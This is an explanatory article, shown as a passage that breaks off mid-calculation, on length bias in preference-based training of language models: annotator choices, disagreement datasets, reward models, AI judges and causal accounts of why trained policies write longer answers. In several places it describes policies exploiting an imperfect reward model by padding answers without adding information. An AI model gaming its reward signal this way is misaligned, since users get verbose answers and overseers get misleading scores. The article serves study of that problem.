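# Response Length Preferences and Length Bias in Language Model Alignment

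## Response length, preference data and reward models

An AI assistant can answer most questions in a sentence or in several pages, and the length depends a good deal on how its developers trained it. Part of that training uses people's choices between answers. Since at least 2020, researchers have reported that models write longer answers after this part of training, which can be a problem because readers don't always want them.

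The question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" can be answered in about 50 words: "It is a way of training a language model on people's choices. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks and turns them into scores. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly." That is enough for someone who met the phrase in a newspaper. A reply of about 350 words has room for a sample comparison, some of the ways the method goes wrong, and the reason for using comparisons when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The extra detail helps a student, but the newspaper reader spends another minute or so reading, has more claims to take on trust, and may have to hunt for the sentence that answered the question. Longer answers also cost more money. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,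 points out in its help page on response length that developers pay per token (a word or piece of a word) and that shorter answers arrive sooner.

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two answers to this same question from different training stages of Tülu 3, an openly released model. The version trained only to imitate example answers produced about 280 words in four paragraphs. The version that also had preference training produced over 500 words, with numbered lists, bold labels, four applications and four challenges, even though its developers had used a variant of preference training that controls for length. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar.

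### Length, verbosity, information and hidden reasoning

Response length is the number of tokens, words or characters in the answer that a user sees. It excludes hidden reasoning, the text that many current models generate before they answer. The two can vary independently, so a model can generate thousands of reasoning tokens before a one-word answer. OpenAI gives developers separate settings for the level of detail in the visible answer and the number of reasoning tokens.

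Verbosity is length relative to what the request calls for. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this definition in the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons. They asked annotators to rate each answer's length on a five-point scale, relative to the length the prompt led them to expect.

| Rating | Label | What the annotator should find |
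|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succinct | As concise as it can be, with nothing beyond the request |
| 2 | Pretty short | On the short side, but some words or details could still go |
| 3 | Intermediate length | Adequate for a full response, neither wordy nor especially concise |
| 4 | Moderately long | On the long side, with room for more before it is fully detailed or rambling |
| 5 | Verbose | Particularly lengthy or detailed, given what the prompt requested |

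In their example, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that also restates the question as a statement and explains the answer is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different ratings if the prompts differ.

By design, the scale does not measure how much information an answer contains. An answer can score a 5 because it is repetitive or because it is rich in detail, and a succinct answer can be wrong, so "verbose" is not a criticism on this scale. A word count cannot show whether a longer answer contains more facts or uses more words for the same facts.

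### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that the annotator preferred. For HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people independently compared the answers. They chose among six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

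To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B, for a prompt *x*, depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, people should be equally likely to pick either answer. If A's score is higher by 1, people should pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

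A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers typically start from a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair they score both answers and compute a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, so the scores can come to depend on any feature of the text that helps predict the labels. Length can be one of these features, even though the formula has no term for it.

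The formula gives each answer a single score for all readers, so the same *r* applies to a person who likes brief replies and a person who likes thorough ones. It also requires preferences to fit a single order. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, a scalar score cannot express a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### From a reward model to a trained policy

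The language model under training goes by the name of policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution π over possible answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

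The first part is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to π<sub>ref</sub>, the model it started from. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to give that answer than π<sub>ref</sub> is. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, sets β to 0.04 in its standard runs. If the policy becomes 20 times likelier to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is then 0.04 × log 20, or about 0.12 points of reward. The change improves the objective if it gains more reward than that.

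Developers need the penalty for drifting from the starting model because a reward model only approximates human preferences. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies against one reward model with progressively weaker penalties. Human labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

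RLHF is now one component of what developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and several related methods use the same kind of data or the same kind of score:

- Best-of-N involves no further training of the policy. It samples N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
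- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. It is especially popular for training on reasoning tasks.
- An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a human, following a written prompt. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reprints, includes the order "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

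Researchers often report the outcome of such comparisons as a win rate, the share in which one model's answer beats another's.

### What one label leaves open

Annotators can choose a longer answer for different reasons that all produce the same label in the dataset. Suppose an annotator picks a 350-word answer over a 50-word one. The longer answer may have included a step that the shorter one left out, in which case the length was part of the quality. Both answers may have been fine, and she likes thorough ones, while a colleague would have picked the other. Or she may have skimmed both, assumed the longer one was more careful, and got nothing from the extra 300 words.

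Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since longer answers can be more informative, but they also treat it as a possible spurious correlation. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, though not to every user. Annotators often disagree about verbosity.

Careful instructions don't fully keep length out of annotators' judgments. Wang and colleagues told their annotators that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Irrelevant padding should count against an answer's clarity, and missing information against its completeness. If two answers still tied, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one. Even so, 31.2% of the written reasons for a preference contained a word related to verbosity, compared with 49.4% for correctness. The verbosity words included "detailed"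 and "comprehensive", which may well be praise for content, so the result doesn't show that annotators broke the rule. It does suggest that people find it hard to explain a choice between answers without mentioning length.

Processing the labels can then hide disagreement. A diverging preference is a pair on which annotators choose opposite answers and at least one of them has a clear preference. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarded the pair if those ratings lay more than two points apart, rounded their average, and left ties out of reward-model training. The scale has no zero, so three ratings that include both signs can pass this filter only as a mix of −1 and +1, whose average rounds to a tie. Every pair used to train the reward model therefore had three retained ratings that favored the same answer. This makes the labels cleaner, but the training data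 no longer show where annotators disagreed over length.

Singhal and colleagues measured how strongly a dataset favours long answers with the length heuristic, a simple rule that always predicts that the longer answer in a pair was preferred. If the rule is right much more than half the time, length predicts the labels, but this may be because the better answers were longer. Length bias is narrower. It is a tendency to score an answer by its length beyond what the length contributes to its value. A reward model can therefore give longer answers higher scores on average without having length bias.

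To test for length bias, an experimenter has to vary an answer's length without changing its value. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with factual questions, comparing a correct answer of about 170 words with a padded version of about 480 and with an incorrect answer of ordinary length. It requires only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed, not that length never matter. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines two tests for AI judges. In the first, the longer answer merely expands on the shorter one, and in the second, the shorter answer is truncated and incomplete. A judge that went by length alone would pick the longer answer in both tests, while one that judged quality would pick it only in the second.

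Such designs work best where a correct or complete answer can be defined. For advice or an essay, the value of another paragraph depends partly on the reader. Removing length from the score altogether does not solve the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

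### Controlling for length in 2020

In an early study, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They chose posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length, but the models still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so length might explain some of the models' apparent superiority.

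To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicted which summary people would prefer based on which policies had written the pair and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry model for whole policies with a length term added. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often people would prefer one policy's summaries if both wrote summaries of the same length. With this correction, the preference for the trained models over the human summaries fell by about 5%, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size without human feedback.

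The adjustment can matter much more than that. On news articles, labellers gave the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summaries 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting to equal length lowered their rating to 5.68, so length accounted for roughly four fifths of the gap. These corrected ratings are hypothetical, though. The regression also removed credit for any extra information in the longer texts, and the trained models' clearest gains had been in coverage.

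Another test in the same study came closer to isolating length bias. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other people compared each edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, the largest reward model rated the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, about as often as people did (88.6%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model rated the edited version higher only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people (the paper's main text gives 62.6% and 76.4%).

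## What annotators and readers choose when answers differ in length

People comparing two answers choose the longer one somewhat more often. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much users care about features such as length, tables and accuracy. The average weight on length is 0.39, so users pick an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one about 60% of the time (σ(0.39) ≈ 0.60). The weight has a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, so someone one standard deviation above the average would pick the longer answer about 67% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below about 52%. Users differ mainly in how much they like length, since only 9% prefer shorter answers. Opinion is more divided on emoji, which 46% dislike, and on tables, which 42% prefer an answer without.

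Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, found a similar preference for longer answers. They collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. For some of these, modelled on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, annotators read two answers on a smartphone, chose one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4, used as a judge, picked it about 60% of the time, and people did so slightly more often. The advantage shrank once the gap passed 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers in these languages contained gibberish. Watts and colleagues call the preference a bias, but they didn't control for quality, so some of the longer answers may have won because they were better.

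People also tend to prefer longer answers when they judge responses to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was generated with access to stored facts about the participant. Among the 291 pairs with a clear preference, relative length was the second-strongest of twelve predictors, after the difference in the number of headings. Holding the other predictors fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.8.

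### Pairs on which annotators choose opposite answers

Researchers need several people's labels for the same pair of answers to study splits such as 60% choosing the longer answer and 40% the shorter, but most public datasets contain only one combined label per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual labels behind two datasets, both built mainly from real users' requests.

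In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose an answer or a tie, and marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues turned these ratings into preferences, treating a difference of 1 as slight and a difference of 2 or more as clear. They also restored the HelpSteer2 pairs that its developers had left out of the public version because annotators disagreed so much.

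Annotators had diverging preferences, meaning they made opposite choices and at least one preference was clear, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators on both sides had clear preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Overall agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

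Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their labels are usable but far from exact. Because a pair could have several causes, they measured agreement in two ways. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

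| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail, explanation or example to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: when to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Errors: mistakes that are hard to spot or that people weigh differently | 14% | 24% |
| Underspecified task: the prompt has two valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
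| Complexity: how much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of clear disagreements in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. Multiplying the rates of clear disagreement by the verbosity percentages suggests that verbosity plays a part in clear disagreements on about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The samples are small, so the verbosity percentages could easily be off by ten points.

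Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, with factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influencing over 75% of them. However, they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. When one response has 356 words and the other has 53, the disagreement looks like it is about verbosity, even if the annotators had other reasons. The researchers also labelled only diverging pairs, so the percentages don't show whether differences in verbosity are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which everyone agreed.

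### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some annotators would choose differently if they saw the same pair again. In the experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% for those they had called slight.

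Suppose that a person who wavers in this way picks the answer they lean towards 80% of the time. Two of their choices will then match in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), which is the observed rate. If four annotators all lean towards the same answer and waver this much, they will fail to be unanimous on about 59% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). That is more than MultiPref's 39%, although MultiPref also allowed ties and Zhang and colleagues required at least one clear preference. A high rate of disagreement therefore can't establish by itself that annotators have different tastes.

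The test-retest figure is too uncertain to settle the question the other way. With 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider if it accounted for there being only ten participants. The pairs were also chosen for differences in the use of personal information, not in length. And someone who changes their choice hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since they may want a thorough answer one day and a quick one three days later.

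Watts and colleagues found steadier judgments. When they repeated a tenth of their comparisons with the order of the answers flipped, over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. Each verdict was the majority vote of three people, which reduces the effect of individual inconsistency, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong, so many choices were probably easy.

Two annotators can also disagree when one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs, and 63% of the disagreements between any two of them were of this kind. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Zhang and colleagues' definition of disagreement already excludes a tie against a choice, but simpler agreement rates count it as a disagreement.

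The best evidence that people have lasting tastes in length comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which participants rated up to four answers to each of their own prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Participants had stable differences in how much weight they gave several features, especially length. Those whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when the feedback came from an earlier conversation than the ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

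Before they started, participants rated how important general priorities were to them, such as whether an AI was factual, creative or safe, but these ratings did not predict how much weight they gave to length. The individual weights were also hard to estimate, because the median participant had only six conversations. Adding personal information improved the prediction of a participant's other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, which is an obstacle to personalised training. The lasting differences between participants seem to be real, but small compared with the variation from one choice to the next.

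### Length as a cue to quality

One explanation for the average preference is that readers who can't easily judge an answer treat its length as a sign that it is correct or careful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same. They showed 179 people multiple-choice or trivia questions with a model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some saw a long explanation (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5). Others saw a short one (a median of 34 words) or a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The wording also expressed low, medium or high confidence, independently of the length.

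People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant gave a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. This is moderate evidence that length made no difference (Bayes factor 0.23). Steyvers and colleagues infer that participants processed the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length.

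Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about readers who can't check an answer independently, but weaker evidence about preference labels, because participants judged correctness and did not choose between two answers.

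In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked people to choose between answers that differed in length and accuracy. They had GPT-4 write several versions of answers to 40 general questions, at about 100 and about 50 words, with and without deliberate errors. One version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two AI models of the time. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

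| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

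Crowd workers rated 100-word answers with major errors above correct 50-word answers. The 55-point difference implies that the flawed answers would win about 58% of the time. Experts rated the correct short answers higher, and their ratings imply that those answers would win about 69% of the time. Both AI judges also rated the correct short answers above the long ones with major errors, but below the long ones with several minor errors.

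The experts were better at catching errors, but they liked length just as much. When both answers were correct, they rated the longer one 133 points higher, compared with 121 for crowd workers. This need not be a bias, since 100 words can contain more useful advice than 50. In a second round, however, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The experts still rated the long answer 140 points above the short one for accuracy, though neither contained an error. GPT-4's difference was only 42 points. Perhaps the experts counted missing detail as inaccuracy, or perhaps their general preference for the fuller answer influenced their accuracy ratings.

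### What people read before they choose

Annotators often decide without reading to the end. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, built an interface that blurs all text except what is under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements show which words a person reads and for how long. They used it to create PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, each judged by three annotators. Mouse tracking works online and needs no special equipment, but it makes reading slower and less natural.

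Annotators rarely skipped words at the start of an answer and skipped more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise the worse answer early and then stop reading it. In 54% of trials, annotators returned to something they had already read, most often the answer they went on to choose.

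This could lead annotators to favour padded answers. If they skip the last paragraph, its content can't affect their choice, but they still see that the answer is long. The dataset doesn't establish that this length sways them, because de Langis and colleagues did not examine whether people who skipped more also favoured longer answers. They did find that annotators who disagreed skimmed about as much as those who agreed, covering 57% of the words compared with 58%. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word instead of 315, and more often went back and forth between the two answers, which looks more like hesitation over a close choice than carelessness.

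*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of people asking an AI about their health, found that 11 participants were more likely to scan longer answers for relevant information than to read them in full. Yet when asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Longer answers also had a drawback, as only one participant in ten directly answered the AI's clarifying questions, partly because people did not always notice them.

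Readers can recognise that an answer is too long and still prefer to read it. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 engineers to compare AI answers with answers accepted by users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. The 363 questions were about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips.

| Engineers' judgment | Human answer | AI answer |
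|---|---|---|
| Contains unnecessary background, summaries or digressions | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Contains repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Gives the better reading experience (6.6% ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

These figures imply that for at least about a quarter of the questions, an engineer called the AI answer verbose but still found it more pleasant to read. Hu and colleagues attribute the preference to fluency and structured presentation. Only one engineer rated each question, and the engineers could see which answer came from an AI, which may have affected all three judgments. Readability is only one part of an answer's usefulness, and about half of the AI answers failed to cover the accepted answer fully.

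### Task, expertise and the wish to check

The right length depends partly on the task. Hu and colleagues found that redundancy was worst when engineers asked for code or debugging help and milder for conceptual questions. This may be since a second explanation is more useful to someone learning a concept than a second solution is to someone fixing a bug. In most of the studies reviewed in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which looked at conversational style more generally, the style that worked better depended on the question, the circumstances and the user's prior knowledge. For example, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were going to eat with friends, but not when they were going to eat alone. Personality did not predict preferred length.

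Differences between tasks can explain why one person's choices vary from prompt to prompt. But two annotators who disagree about a pair of answers have read the same prompt, so the task can explain their disagreement only if they imagine different purposes for it. Annotators have to guess why a stranger asked a question, and Zhang and colleagues found that underspecified prompts accounted for about a fifth of the disagreements they examined.

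The evidence on expertise is mixed. The experts in Wu and Aji's study penalised errors much more than crowd workers did but favoured longer answers about as strongly. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above and below 50%, and found no reliable difference in how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise, and neither experiment tested whether experts want shorter answers in their own field. In Zhang and colleagues' list, the category closest to a disagreement about expertise is complexity, which accounted for only 10% of the diverging pairs.

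A reader who wants to check an answer's reasoning might plausibly choose the longer answer, but it also contains more claims to check, so another reader might choose the shorter one for the same reason. None of these experiments measured what readers did to check an answer or whether that affected their choice. However, Steyvers and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that longer explanations help non-experts spot mistakes.

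Dependence on the task has the broadest support as an explanation for disagreement. The idea that people use length as a cue has the best experimental support, but it mainly explains why they favour longer answers on average. It would explain disagreement only if some annotators relied on length more than others, which Steyvers and colleagues did not test. Reading effort clearly affects how people process long answers, but its effect on their choices is unclear.

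### How reward models and AI judges treat contested pairs

An ideal reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided between them, whatever their reasons. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 8 billion parameters and examining 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One HelpSteer2 model was trained to predict the annotators' combined 1-to-5 ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points when they diverged. For the most contested pairs, with clear preferences on both sides, the difference was 1.34 points, almost as large as when annotators agreed. Even when most annotators had called a tie, it was 0.86 points.

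Zhang and colleagues then tried training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. This made the models less decisive overall, but no better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones. They measured this ability as the probability that a model's scores for the two responses would be closer in a random contested pair than in a random agreed one. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

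Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each answer instead of a single score. The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_A s_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for an annotator's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. Training fits the probabilities of these outcomes to the full spread of the annotators' labels, so the model can represent differences in disagreement that a single score cannot. Suppose answer A has a mean 1 point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 0.1% of annotators will prefer B. If the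 standard deviation is 2, it predicts about 23%.

On MultiPref, the distributional model was as accurate as the standard one at predicting individual choices (66% for both), and the score for recognising contested pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65, with slightly lower accuracy. The gains are modest, and the models predict only that people will disagree about an answer, not whether they will disagree about its length or who would want the shorter version.

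AI judges also often picked a winner when annotators disagreed. Using a standard prompt for comparing answers, Zhang and colleagues' judge declared a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 64.6% and 57.3%. In a separate test with underspecified prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A clarifying question is usually the shorter reply, so optimising for such a judge might produce longer answers even if the judge had no preference for length itself.

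Zhang and colleagues also used a distributional model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on AI judges. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a dispute over whether to refuse and 8 were underspecified. In six of the underspecified cases a model asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five times. They recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks so that a model doesn't lose points for a reasonable policy that some users dislike. This would make the scores fairer but also remove many of the cases where a good assistant should adapt its answer to the user.

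## Why a single fitted reward favours longer answers

People choose the longer of two answers only somewhat more often than the shorter one, but a language model trained on their choices can write the longer one almost every time. Theory suggests this happens in three steps. The reward model may score answers higher for being long because longer answers tend to be better. It also fits a single score to people with different preferences. Training then turns a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the policy writes each answer.

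### Length and quality have common causes

A writer who knows more about a subject, or puts in more effort, usually produces an answer that is both longer and better. In a causal graph, effort increases the information in an answer. More information makes the answer longer, because it takes words to state, and also improves its quality, which affects the annotator's choice. In this graph, longer answers win more often because they tend to be better, even though length itself doesn't affect the choice.

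*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds an arrow to the causal diagram directly from length to the annotator's choice, to represent annotators who are swayed by length itself. The data may not be enough to tell whether this arrow exists. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that they are not enough in the extreme case where length and quality are perfectly correlated. In that case, for any score that depends only on quality, another score gives some weight to length and makes the same prediction for every pair.

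Real data are less extreme, but the two are still hard to separate. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, point out that changing an answer's length typically changes its content too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add that answers both complete and succinct are rare, and these are the examples a model would need.

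Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such correlations harm reward models, using truthfulness and instruction-following instead of length. They generated preference labels from a fixed formula that combined the two, and varied how strongly they were correlated in the training data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% with uncorrelated training data to 57.8% with a training correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown the problem.

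Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculate how much weight a simple model gives to a feature that has no value of its own. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features and that training changes the weights only a little. Let *q* be the chosen answer's advantage in quality over the rejected one, and *ℓ* its advantage in length. With just these two features, the weight on length is a positive multiple of

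$$\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]$$

The weight on length is positive if the chosen answers are longer, on average, than their quality advantage would predict. Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight is generally not zero. But it is zero if quality fully accounts for the extra length, so correlation alone doesn't make a model reward length. That happens only if annotators respond to length itself or the model fails to capture part of the quality they respond to.

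A reward model will almost always miss some aspect of quality. Suppose it can't detect factual errors in a set of paired medical answers, and the longer answer was better in 65% of the pairs. Its most accurate prediction is to score the longer answer higher by log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points. It will give padded answers the same bonus unless it can detect padding. This is omitted-variable bias, where a model attributes the effect of a feature it doesn't measure to one it does.

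More data of the same kind won't remove the bonus, because the bonus is correct on average for those data. Moya and colleagues describe one example in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of their work. A neural network was right on only about 25% of pairs in which the misleading features pointed the wrong way, and its accuracy on those pairs stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

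The bonus for length does no harm as long as length correlates with quality as it did in the training data. Optimising a policy can weaken this correlation, because the policy can learn to add words without adding information.

### Why reward models can learn length early

Moya and colleagues also analyse the first step of training. The model then has no preference between the two answers in any pair, so every pair counts equally and the first update follows the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. Length differs in nearly every pair, and the longer answer tends to be chosen whatever the topic. A correct drug dose matters in only a few prompts, so it contributes little to the average. Later updates can still reduce the weight on length.

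How much a network relies on a feature also depends on how easily it can extract that feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this the feature's availability, and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the right label. They trained networks on artificial data with two features, one that gave the right label 90% of the time and another that gave it 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Some reliance on the stronger signal is statistically sensible because it correlates with the label, but the networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

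Length is probably highly available. Every word contributes to it, and it can be read the same way for every prompt, whereas checking a proof and checking a recipe require different knowledge. However, Hermann and colleagues tested artificial data and images, not answers of different lengths. Networks also don't always learn the misleading feature first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment on bird photographs in which a network learned one misleading feature faster than the true label and another more slowly.

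The most direct evidence on length comes from Singhal and colleagues, who tracked how confidently a reward model predicted the preferred answer in each training pair. The model had almost no confidence on most pairs. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer when it was right and nearly always did when it was wrong.

### One score for people with opposite tastes

A reward model that measured quality perfectly would still have to give one score to each answer. Suppose 60% of users choose the long answer nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose the short answer nine times in ten. If the dataset doesn't identify the users, the long answer wins in

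$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$$

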